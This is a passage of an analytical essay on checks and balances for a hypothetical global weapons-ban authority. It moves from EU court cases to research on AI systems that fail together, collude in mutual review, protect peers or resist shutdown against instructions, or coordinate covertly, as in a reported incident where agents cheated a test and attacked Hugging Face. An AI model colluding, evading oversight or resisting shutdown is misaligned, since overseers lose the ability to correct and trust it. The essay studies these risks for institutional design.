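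*Roquette Frères* (1980) concerned production limits on isoglucose, a sweetener made from starch. The Council had to consult the Parliament on the limits but did not have to follow its advice. It asked for an opinion in March 1979 and adopted the law in June without receiving one. Roquette, a French starch company, sued with the Parliament's support. The Court annulled the law because the Council had to give the Parliament a real chance to deliver its opinion, for example by requesting an emergency session, and not just ask for one.

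The Parliament gained the power to delay a law but not to block it. This gave it some leverage, because a Council in a hurry might offer concessions for a quick opinion. But the Council then consulted the Parliament and reimposed the sweetener limits retroactively, and the Court upheld them in 1982. The Court also limited the delaying power in 1995, when it rejected the Parliament's complaint about an urgent law because the Parliament had agreed to treat the law as urgent and then adjourned without discussing it.

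In the *Chernobyl* case of 1990, the Court allowed the Parliament to sue when its own powers were at stake. After the nuclear accident of 1986, the Council had set limits on radioactivity in food under a treaty article that required it only to consult the Parliament. The Parliament wanted a different article that would have given it more influence. However, the treaty did not list the Parliament among those who could ask the Court to annul a law, and in 1988 the Court had refused to add it. The judges now reasoned that the Parliament's powers would mean little if it had to rely on others to defend them.

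The Parliament lost the dispute over radioactive food in 1991 but kept the right to sue, which the member countries later wrote into the treaties and widened. The Commission and the Council have also won cases about their powers. In 2015 the Court confirmed that the Commission could withdraw a proposal if the Council and Parliament were about to defeat the proposal's purpose. In 2016 the Council won a case against the Commission for signing a financial understanding with Switzerland without the Council's approval.

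These cases show institutions defending their own powers, as Madison hoped, through lawsuits that required little sacrifice. But the losing institution could not have used force to defy the Court, and the national governments expected it to obey. A global authority could easily let its branches sue each other, but it would be much harder to reproduce these reasons for obeying the rulings.

### How the Santer Commission fell

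The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only with two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. In December 1998 it refused to approve the Commission's accounts for 1996. That month a Commission auditor, Paul van Buitenen, gave members of the Parliament documents about fraud and favouritism, and the Commission suspended him on half pay. A motion to dismiss Jacques Santer's Commission failed in January 1999, with 232 votes for and 293 against.

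Party loyalty helped save the Commission at first. The Socialists were the largest group in the Parliament, and Édith Cresson, the most criticized commissioner, was a French Socialist. To avoid dismissal, the Commission accepted an inquiry by five independent experts. They reported on 15 March that Cresson had hired a friend, a dentist, as a scientific adviser, and that he had done little useful work. They found no commissioner directly involved in fraud, but wrote that it was difficult to find anyone with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". The Socialists then turned against the Commission, and it resigned that night.

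The threat of dismissal worked even though the only vote to dismiss had failed. It depended on a leak, a free press and experts who did not answer to the Commission. If the weapons-ban authority's assembly opened a similar inquiry, the operations arm could try to keep experts away from its records, so the experts would need access before a scandal began.

### Article 122 and the choice of procedure

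Under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" without the Parliament's consent. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), supporters have praised the article for helping the Union react quickly to crises. Because the article avoids the need for the Parliament's consent, the Commission and the Council also have an incentive to describe a measure as a response to economic trouble.

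In March 2025 the Commission used Article 122 to propose Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a plan for up to €150 billion in loans for countries to buy weapons together. The European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* reports that its members met twice about the effect on the budget but had no vote on the law. The Council adopted it on 27 May, six days after the second meeting.

The Parliament sued on 20 August. According to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), the Parliament argues that SAFE is really industrial policy, so the Council should have used Article 173, which would have required the Parliament's agreement. The Parliament also argues that the Council did not properly explain its choice. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly argued that an emergency clause cannot supply enough democratic legitimacy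 for a lasting change in defence policy. SAFE loans can run for 45 years. The Commission replied that Article 122 is the "sole and appropriate legal basis", Eunews reported.

No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. The Parliament had asked the Court to leave SAFE in force until it ruled, which kept the dispute over powers separate from the question of whether Europe needed the loans. But this also gave the Council no reason to wait. Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) reported in October that the first round of SAFE was finishing, fourteen months after the Parliament went to court. A victory for the Parliament may therefore do more to protect its vote on the next such law than to change this one.

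The second dispute concerns up to €210 billion of Russian state assets in Europe. The Union had frozen them under its foreign-policy rules, so the freeze could be renewed every six months only if all member governments agreed. Hungary had threatened to refuse. On 12 December 2025 the Council moved the freeze to Article 122, which requires only a qualified majority and no regular renewal. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the move but could not block it.

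A qualified majority normally means 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the population. Hungary and Slovakia together have about 3 per cent of the population. Either could have ended the old freeze alone, but to stop the new one they would have needed at least two more countries and a combined share of more than 35 per cent of the population, or 11 more countries of any size. The Parliament had no vote either, but the change of procedure mainly removed a national veto.

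The Council argued that Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage in Europe, which would harm the economy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) replies that the new freeze is almost identical to the old one, so it is hard to see why the old one counts as punishing Russia and the new one as protecting the economy. It concludes that the new freeze mainly serves foreign policy, and that the treaties do not allow the Council to avoid unanimity by choosing another article. A comment on the essay objected that the Court had not yet interpreted the current version of this rule, and had let other economic laws pursue foreign-policy aims.

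Both disputes depend on how judges identify a law's purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026) summarizes seven rulings from November against Poland, which had argued that several climate laws required unanimity. The judges repeated that the choice of treaty article depends mainly on a law's aim and content, not on its likely effects, which are speculative. This test limits the Council's freedom to relabel a law but also gives it a reason to write the most useful aim into the law's introduction.

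Russia's central bank asked the General Court in March 2026 to annul the new freeze. It argues that the freeze denies it access to justice and that the Council needed a unanimous vote to impose it. РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026), from a Russian legal news agency, reports that by October the court had let 12 countries, the Commission and the Union's foreign-policy chief join the case on the Council's side. No judgment had been reported in this case or the SAFE case by early December. *From Security to Economics* rated Russia's chances very low and considered a challenge from an outvoted member country more dangerous.

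In 2023 the Parliament proposed replacing Article 122 with a clause that would let it and the Council jointly give the Commission extraordinary powers for a fixed period. Every member country would have to agree to that treaty change. A new global authority could adopt a rule at its founding that any measure fitting two procedures must use the one that requires more branches to consent. The operations arm would then gain nothing by calling a permanent change to the weapons thresholds an urgent safety measure.

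### National parliaments and the yellow card

National parliaments can also object to a draft EU law within eight weeks if they think their countries could deal with the problem themselves. Each country's parliament has two votes, shared between its chambers if it has more than one. If a third of the votes are against the draft, or a quarter for some police and justice matters, the Commission must reconsider it, a procedure called a yellow card. The Commission can withdraw the draft, change it or keep it, but it must give reasons.

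National parliaments issued the first yellow card in 2012, against a draft known as Monti II on how the right to strike relates to companies' freedom to work across borders. They cast 19 of their 54 votes against it, one more than they needed. The Commission withdrew the draft in September but denied that the draft intruded on national powers. It said the draft lacked enough support in the European Parliament and in the Council, which would have had to approve it unanimously.

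The first yellow card may have made that lack of support more obvious, so its own effect is hard to judge. The effect of the next two is clearer, because the Commission kept its 2013 plan for a European public prosecutor and its 2016 plan on the pay of workers sent abroad, and both became law in some form. National parliaments had given the Commission a reason to reconsider, but it faced no consequences if it refused.

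A country can also sue on its parliament's behalf. The first such case came from a minority of the French National Assembly, which challenged a 2024 law requiring countries to help one another with asylum seekers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) reports that Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the judges to dismiss it. She thought such a case could consider only whether the countries could have handled the problem themselves, not whether the Union had the power to act or had gone too far. But she wanted the judges to demand specific reasons for acting at EU level instead of a stock formula.

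For the weapons-ban authority, the yellow card would be most useful for a new threshold that does not need to take effect immediately. If a third of national parliaments objected, the assembly might have to approve the threshold again by a larger majority. Without such a rule, the operations arm could reply to the objections and proceed anyway.

### Are checks enough without an opposition?

Andreas Follesdal, a political philosopher, and Simon Hix, a political scientist, argued in 2006 that such checks do not make the Union democratic. Its institutions might produce policies that most people like, but an enlightened dictator could do that for a while. In a democracy, rival leaders also offer rival programmes, and voters can replace one group of leaders with another. Voters learn from this contest what their choices are, and it often changes what they want. European elections, however, were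 mostly contests between national parties about national issues. People who disliked a European policy had no opposition to vote for, so they might turn against the Union itself.

Follesdal and Hix were answering the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who had defended the Union. He argued that elected national governments already control it, that it needs very broad agreement to act, and that most of its work is the kind democracies often give to judges, central bankers or technical experts. He also argued that few voters care enough about such subjects to follow a contest over them. Follesdal and Hix responded that many EU policies create winners and losers, so experts cannot settle them by finding the best answer for everyone.

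The Union has since tried something close to what they wanted. In 2014 the main European party groups each named a candidate for Commission president, and the winning group's candidate, Jean-Claude Juncker, got the job. Turnout was 42.6 per cent, slightly below the 43 per cent of 2009. In 2019 turnout rose to about 51 per cent, but national leaders then ignored the groups' candidates and nominated Ursula von der Leyen. Two elections can't settle the argument, but naming candidates was not enough to create a lively contest.

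Moravcsik's defence would suit a global authority that only counted machines and measured chemicals. But the assembly would also have to choose which countries' factories must close and how much risk to accept, and people would reasonably disagree about both. Without an opposition that could win office and change those decisions, the losers could only oppose the authority as a whole, which the operations arm might treat as a threat. An organized minority in the assembly, with its own candidate for commander, would let them seek different decisions without opposing the authority itself.

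### What the Union cannot do to its members

The Union has no army or police force of its own that could coerce a member country. Its border agency, Frontex, employs armed officers, but they work under the host country's instructions. The Court can fine a country, and the Commission can deduct an unpaid fine from the money it sends there, as it did with Poland. This works only on countries that want the money. No institution in the Union has had to restrain another that controlled all the armed force, so the cases on institutional balance cannot show whether a court could.

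The Court's control is also weakest in the area most like a global authority's work. The treaties largely exclude foreign and security policy from its review. In 2014 the Court blocked a plan for the Union to join the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the human rights court in Strasbourg could then have reviewed security decisions that the Court itself could not. A revised plan is due for a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, argues that the Court should refuse again because this part of the treaties has not changed. A similar exception for security would exempt nearly all of a global authority's work from judicial review.

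In ordinary cases, the Court relies on national judges to ask it about EU law and apply the answers. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court refused to follow one of the Court's rulings on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. National officials can also make a right hard to use. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes how Hungary has expelled foreigners as security risks without telling them why, although the Court had limited such secrecy in a 2013 case. Hungarian judges can see the classified file, but the person it concerns cannot respond to its contents. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, has spent seven years contesting the practice.

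This dependence slows the Union down but also restrains it, because most EU law would go unenforced if national courts and governments stopped cooperating. An operations arm with its own drones would not need their help, so it would not face this restraint.

Members can also leave the Union. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left in January 2020, at considerable economic cost, and no European force tried to stop it. Because members can leave, the Union's institutions have a reason not to push a country too far. A weapons ban could not let its members leave in the same way, because a country that left could build the weapon.

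## Would separately built AI systems fail independently?

The European Union's institutions depend on national officials who can refuse to cooperate. An authority with its own drones might instead use AI systems to check each other. In the weapons-ban authority, one system could propose closing a factory, a second could review the proposal, and a third could carry it out only if it found the order lawful. A mistaken closure would have to get past all three systems, which might make different mistakes if different companies had built them.

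If two systems fail independently, each at rate *p*, they fail together at rate *p*². If *p* is 1 per cent, both fail in 0.01 per cent of cases.

### When both systems find the same cases hard

Some cases are harder than others, which undermines this calculation even if the builders never speak to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied software in which several programs do the same job and a majority vote decides the output. They measured an input's difficulty by the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is then

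p² + σ²,

where *p* is the average difficulty, which equals the failure rate of a typical program, and σ² is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so failures are independent only in that case.

Suppose the authority uses two systems to check each of 100,000 factories a year. Both systems always judge 98 per cent of the factories correctly. The other 2 per cent are hard, perhaps because their machines have several legitimate uses, and each system gets half of these wrong. Each system therefore fails on 1,000 factories, or 1 per cent. Both fail on a quarter of the 2,000 hard ones, which is 500 factories, or 0.5 per cent. This is fifty times the 10 shared failures expected if the systems failed independently. (In the formula, *p*² is 0.0001 and σ² is 0.0049.) With a third such system, all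 three would fail on 250 factories a year, compared with one every ten years if their failures were independent.

These figures assume that cases arrive at random, but someone hiding a weapon would try to make the factory look like one of the hard cases. If that always worked, two systems would both miss the weapon 25 per cent of the time instead of 0.5 per cent.

Voting has a similar weakness. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five programs reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the programs failed independently, the vote would reduce it more than a hundred-thousandfold. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding programs to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

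Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same pool of builders and methods. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller considered programs built by deliberately different methods. Joint failures then depend on whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Suppose the first system's 2,000 hard factories are entirely different from the second's. Each system still fails on 1,000 factories, but they never fail together, which is better than independence. If the two systems share half of their hard cases, they fail together on 250 factories.

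Littlewood and Miller showed that two systems can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case, even if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. The authority could therefore pair a system that studies satellite images with one that traces purchases of materials, since a factory that looks ordinary from above may still have bought suspicious materials.

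### Twenty-seven students and 48 AI-written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities separately wrote the same program. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

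The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the published statistics imply that this would have happened on about 126 if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Some students made the same geometry mistake, such as checking for only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. The shared faults probably did not come from copying or one teacher's habits, because the instructors had told the students not to discuss the project and the faults involved programs from both universities.

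Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility is that testing catches unusual mistakes and misses those the systems share. If so, an authority that tested its AI systems thoroughly might end up with systems that rarely fail but, when they do, usually fail together.

Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The pair had originally drawn a fairly modest conclusion from their study of one small program. They thought redundancy might still be useful, though less so than if the versions failed independently.

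*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the next million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 158 pairs, the two programs came from different coding tools and each failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. The most common error was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

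Voting still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for about 218 of the 387, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting did less to reduce failures from mistakes that many programs shared. Like the students, the AI tools all worked from the same specification, and an authority's systems would all have to interpret the same mandate.

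### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A reviewer that makes the same mistake as the first system will approve it, whereas one that makes a different mistake will at least disagree, which might prompt someone to look again. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. They compared 71 models on one set of questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. In the second set the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

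Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An authority would therefore need to know how its suppliers had built their systems.

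*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a comparison of 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers then had models mark one another's answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent. But the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version with known answers, with 51 per cent against the small Qwen model's 41 per cent.

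*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among three or five programs achieved about 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell to about a quarter. Changing the instructions made little difference, which suggests that telling one copy of a model to act as inspector and another as judge would add little protection. Failures were also more alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program had to handle.

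In this study, however, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, whereas Kim's and Goel's teams had found the opposite. One possible reason is that the studies measured different things, since two models can fail the same test of a program without giving the same wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that their stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. They did not test the largest models available, so it is uncertain whether progress will make different systems' mistakes more or less alike.

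An authority could test many systems and choose those that fail on different cases. For the best-matched pair of models in Nogueira's study, voting achieved 59 per cent of the possible improvement with three programs and 69 per cent with five. But choosing systems this way requires several developers. In MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario, the project that becomes the world government may block its competitors, so the proposing and reviewing systems might come from the same laboratory.

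Testing also cannot prove that very rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. It would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than that. This is another reason to let the machines take only reversible steps on their own, such as cutting power.

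### Seven historical institutions run by AI

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, tested whether the arrangement of AI agents affects how well they work. They turned seven historical governments into sets of instructions that say which agent proposes, which reviews, which acts and where the work goes next. Within each test, the same language model played every role. They tried three models on 23 tasks, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email, and scored each task from 0 to 100 per cent. The average scores were:

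| Arrangement | How it works | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31 | 22 | 64 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of specialists | 80 | 30 | 65 |
| Soviet Union | Chain of specialists | 62 | 9 | 63 |
| Mongol Empire | Chain of specialists | 59 | 67 | 46 |
| Tang China | One reviewer, who can send work back | 88 | 22 | 27 |
| "US Federal" | Five reviewers, any of whom can end the task | 43 | 13 | 51 |
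| Edo Japan | Four agents work in parallel | 84 | 12 | 88 |
| Athens | Seven agents vote | 68 | 13 | 58 |

With two of the three models, the "US Federal" version did worse than a single agent. With MiniMax, it scored zero on 12 of the 23 tasks because a rejection by any reviewer ended the task. On a harder set of 104 tasks, it came last with two of the models and slightly above average with the third. These results are weak evidence about the American constitution, because Congress can amend a bill and pass it again after a veto.

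Tang China's version is closest to the plan in which one system proposes, another reviews and a third acts. One office drafted a plan, a second could return it for revision, and six ministries carried it out. This was the best arrangement with MiniMax, but with Kimi the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row. In 18 of the 23 tasks, the agents reached the limit of 32 steps without getting approval. In the weapons-ban authority, a loop like this could leave a weapon in place because the proposing and reviewing systems never agreed on a plan.

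No arrangement was best with all three models. There were only 23 tasks, so each task was worth more than four points. The scores also don't measure whether a reviewer would stop a task that should not go ahead, because the agents were supposed to complete every task.

Suppose the operations arm issues 1,000 orders, of which 50 are unlawful. If reviewers are scored only on the share of lawful orders they approve, one that approves everything scores 100 per cent. Another that stops all 50 unlawful orders, but also 20 lawful ones by mistake, scores about 98 per cent, even though it would make a much better tribunal. A useful test would include unlawful orders and count both unlawful orders approved and lawful orders stopped.

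Fei and colleagues' software also has an option to approve a plan automatically after a set number of rejections. This stops an office assistant from getting stuck, but in the authority it would let the commander get a plan approved just by asking often enough.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) came closer to measuring restraint in *Where Reliability Lives*. They built a simulated mining settlement in which a software ledger checked every attempted action against the actual state of the world. When they gave the inhabitants false information, the ledger rejected all 5,455 invalid actions that followed. It also kept rejecting invalid actions after a language model replaced the inhabitants' original programming. However, the experiment did not include a capable agent trying to get around the ledger.

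The ledger worked differently from the agents it checked, the kind of variety Littlewood and Miller recommended. The key check in the authority's drones would also work differently from a language model, so it would not share the model's misreadings of the evidence. But it could not assess whether the machines in the vaccine plant were suspicious, so the tribunal would still need people or a more capable system for that.

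### Would different constitutions help?

AI companies write constitutions or model specs, which set out the values they want their models to have, and use them in training. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each leading company should build many kinds of AI from many constitutions to reduce risk, increase political legitimacy, produce benefits that no single set of values would, and avoid locking in one set of values.

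As with extra watchdogs, the effect on risk depends on what each system can do alone. Suppose each constitution has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If all the systems share one constitution, there is a 5 per cent chance that they are all flawed. If ten systems have separate constitutions, the chance that all ten are flawed is almost zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 40 per cent. The authority would be safer with ten constitutions if a flawed system needed the others' consent to act, but less safe if each system had its own drones and could use them alone.

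The systems may also differ less than their constitutions do. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared models trained on two constitutions. One constitution put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination, but the models' benchmark scores were similar. One participant in an online discussion, *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, was confident that models from several companies were more alike than Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents would suggest. That is only an opinion, but it is plausible if the companies use similar data and training methods.

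Giving the AI systems different constitutions would help most with value judgments, such as whether a 5 per cent suspicion justifies closing a plant that makes vaccines. It would help less with shared factual errors, such as both systems mistaking a fermentation tank for part of a weapon. To make those less likely, the authority would need systems with different sensors, training data and methods.

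Disagreement about values would also lead to more rejections, and the operations arm might ask for a reviewer whose constitution was closer to its own system's. The tribunal should therefore choose its own system's constitution, and the operations arm should have no power to change it. Even then, systems with different values might find a reason to cooperate against the people they serve.

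## Would AI branches check one another or act together?

Madison relied on ambition to make officials defend their branch, but an AI system doing a judge's work might not care what happened to the tribunal. Its developers could train it to want to keep its office and powers, but that would give it a reason to resist if the assembly tried to replace it. It could also make its office safer by taking power from the other branches.

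One possible solution is to train the system to be loyal to a role instead of giving it ambition. The tribunal's system would apply the rules of its office, refuse orders that broke them, and hand over to a successor when the assembly lawfully replaced it. Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can keep to an assigned role without any stake in it, but that rewards and the behaviour of other systems can easily change how they act.

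### Loyalty to a role

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave AI agents arbitrary group labels and had them share points over ten rounds. The agents came to favour their own group because they had watched its members favour one another. The favouritism almost disappeared when Chen showed them invented histories in which members treated everyone equally, and it reversed when the histories showed their own group favouring the other. An arbitrary label is much weaker than a trained role, but if loyalty to a branch works similarly, an AI on the tribunal that saw its colleagues defer to the operations arm would probably start deferring too.

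In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) came closer to testing checks and balances by having two agents check each other's work. Each looked for bugs in a short program and told the other what it had found. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after seeing the complete record, but the messages were too short to include it, so the only way to obey was to reject the work. But agents were rewarded for correct verdicts, which favoured accepting because the work was usually sound.

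New agents began by rejecting, even though they had no stake in the rule. With a reward on offer, many pairs drifted into accepting each other's work. Cahyono saved the histories of 15 such pairs for each of three models, then restarted them under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents went on breaking the rule:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
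|---|---|---|---|
| None; reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for each breach | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent did not solve the problem either. Without a reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still broke it in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With a reward, the pair usually began colluding again, and did so within five episodes in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. The agents had learned a habit that did not depend on a particular partner, unlike a bargain based on future favours, which rotating officials can break up.

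The agents may have been ignoring a rule they couldn't follow rather than plotting. When Cahyono let them send complete records and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The weapons-ban authority should therefore give its AI systems rules they can follow. It could also clear their memories regularly, but a tribunal needs to remember its earlier rulings, and agents with partial memories usually kept colluding.

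### Protecting another system

A reviewer may also go easy on a system to save it from being shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to assess another AI system or manage its files at a fictional company. If they did the job properly, the company would shut the other system down. Nobody asked the models to protect it, but all eight sometimes did so against their instructions. In some tests they did so up to 99 per cent of the time, and they did so more often for systems that had cooperated with them.

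Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 often objected openly and argued that the other system deserved an appeal. A tribunal might welcome an open objection because people can consider and overrule it.

The same experiments bear on whether AI systems would try to keep their own positions. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it had information about another system, compared with 1 per cent when it did not. Kahn also reports that Google DeepMind researchers found almost no self-preservation once they removed prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. Potter's team said its own prompts contained no such language. Developers may therefore be able to avoid accidentally creating ambition in a system working alone, but find this harder when several systems work together.

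*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the general pattern, although some of the rates were very different. The study also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. Across four models, it found no significant difference in how much the reviewers protected people and machines, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found slight favouritism of this kind. Models went along with a majority 13.3 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4 per cent when the majority were AI systems and the minority were human.

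If the tribunal's AI spared the operations arm's AI out of general kindness, it would still be a poor judge. To guard against this, the authority could avoid telling a reviewer what will happen to a system that fails its review.

### When would collusion be a losing strategy?

The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that people can use AI systems they don't trust, as long as the systems have good reason not to collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from a section of his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

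| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If some refuse to join | Collusion still works | Collusion fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free between any two systems | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all | Incomplete |

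Drexler thinks designers would often choose the right-hand column anyway. Different systems produce a wider range of proposals, for example, and independent critics catch more mistakes. In his scheme, AI systems would propose and criticize plans, and people would choose among them.

A made-up example shows how these conditions can make collusion unprofitable. Suppose that six AI systems could hide an unlawful raid, but any one of them could expose it. If all six stay silent, each gains 10. If any of them report the raid, those that reported it gain 2 each and those that stayed silent lose 5 each. If one system estimates that each of the others has an independent 80 per cent chance of staying silent, the chance that all five do so is about 33 per cent. Staying silent is then worth 0.33 × 10 − 0.67 × 5, or slightly less than zero, so the system does better by reporting and gaining 2.

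If the systems can talk privately and each becomes 95 per cent sure that any other will stay silent, the chance that all five do so rises to 77 per cent. Joining is then worth about 6.6, which makes collusion worthwhile.

The example assumes that designers can control which systems communicate, and that each system cares only about its own gain. An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on both assumptions. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents working in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. The incident shows that a plan to keep systems apart can fail, although Drexler could reply that free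 communication is one of the conditions he warned about.

An authority with three AI branches would also have trouble meeting some of his conditions. It would have few systems, and they would deal with one another for years. The tribunal would need to publish its rulings so that people could act on them, and the other branches could then easily observe its behaviour. The authority could still limit private messages and let each branch stop an unlawful action on its own.

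### Evidence from simulated markets

Economists have tested several of these conditions by letting AI systems set prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told two AI sellers to maximize long-run profit but did not ask them to cooperate. Their prices settled about 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one seller pursued only immediate profit, the figure fell to 10 per cent, and when one had less information about past prices, it fell to 7 per cent. Replacing one seller with a simpler learning algorithm reduced it to between 2 and 8 per cent.

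Adding sellers helped less consistently. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the small one followed the large one's lead. If these results carry over to government, giving the tribunal a bigger version of the operations arm's model would do little to prevent collusion, and giving it different goals, information and methods would do more.

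AI sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also colluded more when they could message one another privately. Oversight by a regulator reduced the collusion but could fail to stop it when the sellers were under urgent pressure. A weapons-ban authority would often be under such pressure. Most evidence on collusion comes from simulations, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes, and few studies have observed AI agents trading with one another in a live market.

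Sellers can keep prices high without having made even an unspoken bargain. In a working cartel, members punish anyone who undercuts the others. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by copying a simulated market partway through, forcing one seller to cut its price in the copy, and comparing what its rival did in each version. Of nine pricing models that had received instructions but no special training, one punished the cut. Others kept prices high by following fixed rules that ignored the market. Two AI branches might similarly tolerate each other's abuses out of habit, in which case rewarding them for reporting abuses might have little effect.

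Tran and Yu also trained small models against a rival that kept undercutting them. In four of nine training runs, the model learned to match the cuts closely enough to make cheating unprofitable. Starting a price war would have worked better, but the model learned to do that only when the researchers forced price wars into its training. Even then, in three of four runs, it mostly used them in situations like those it had trained on. This matters for role loyalty because a tribunal system trained to resist familiar abuses might not resist a new one. But these models were tiny, and larger ones may generalize better.

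### Bargains that leave people out

Today's models may be a poor guide to systems that can reason about one another much better than people can. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that setting such systems against one another would eventually stop working. In his account, they could study one another's code, predict who would keep a promise, and divide the gains without fighting. People could not join the bargain because they could not reason reliably about the code. In the unlawful raid example, each system might be almost certain that the others would stay silent.

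The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organization that studies emerging technology, is more optimistic. Its book *Gaming the Future* proposes creating many different AI systems that would keep one another in check, much as the US constitution sets the parts of government against one another. The systems would deal with people and one another voluntarily, under property rights and contracts that future systems would rather join than replace. The book also argues that a single power ruling the world must be avoided no matter what, an objection that would probably apply to a single stabilizing authority even if it had several branches.

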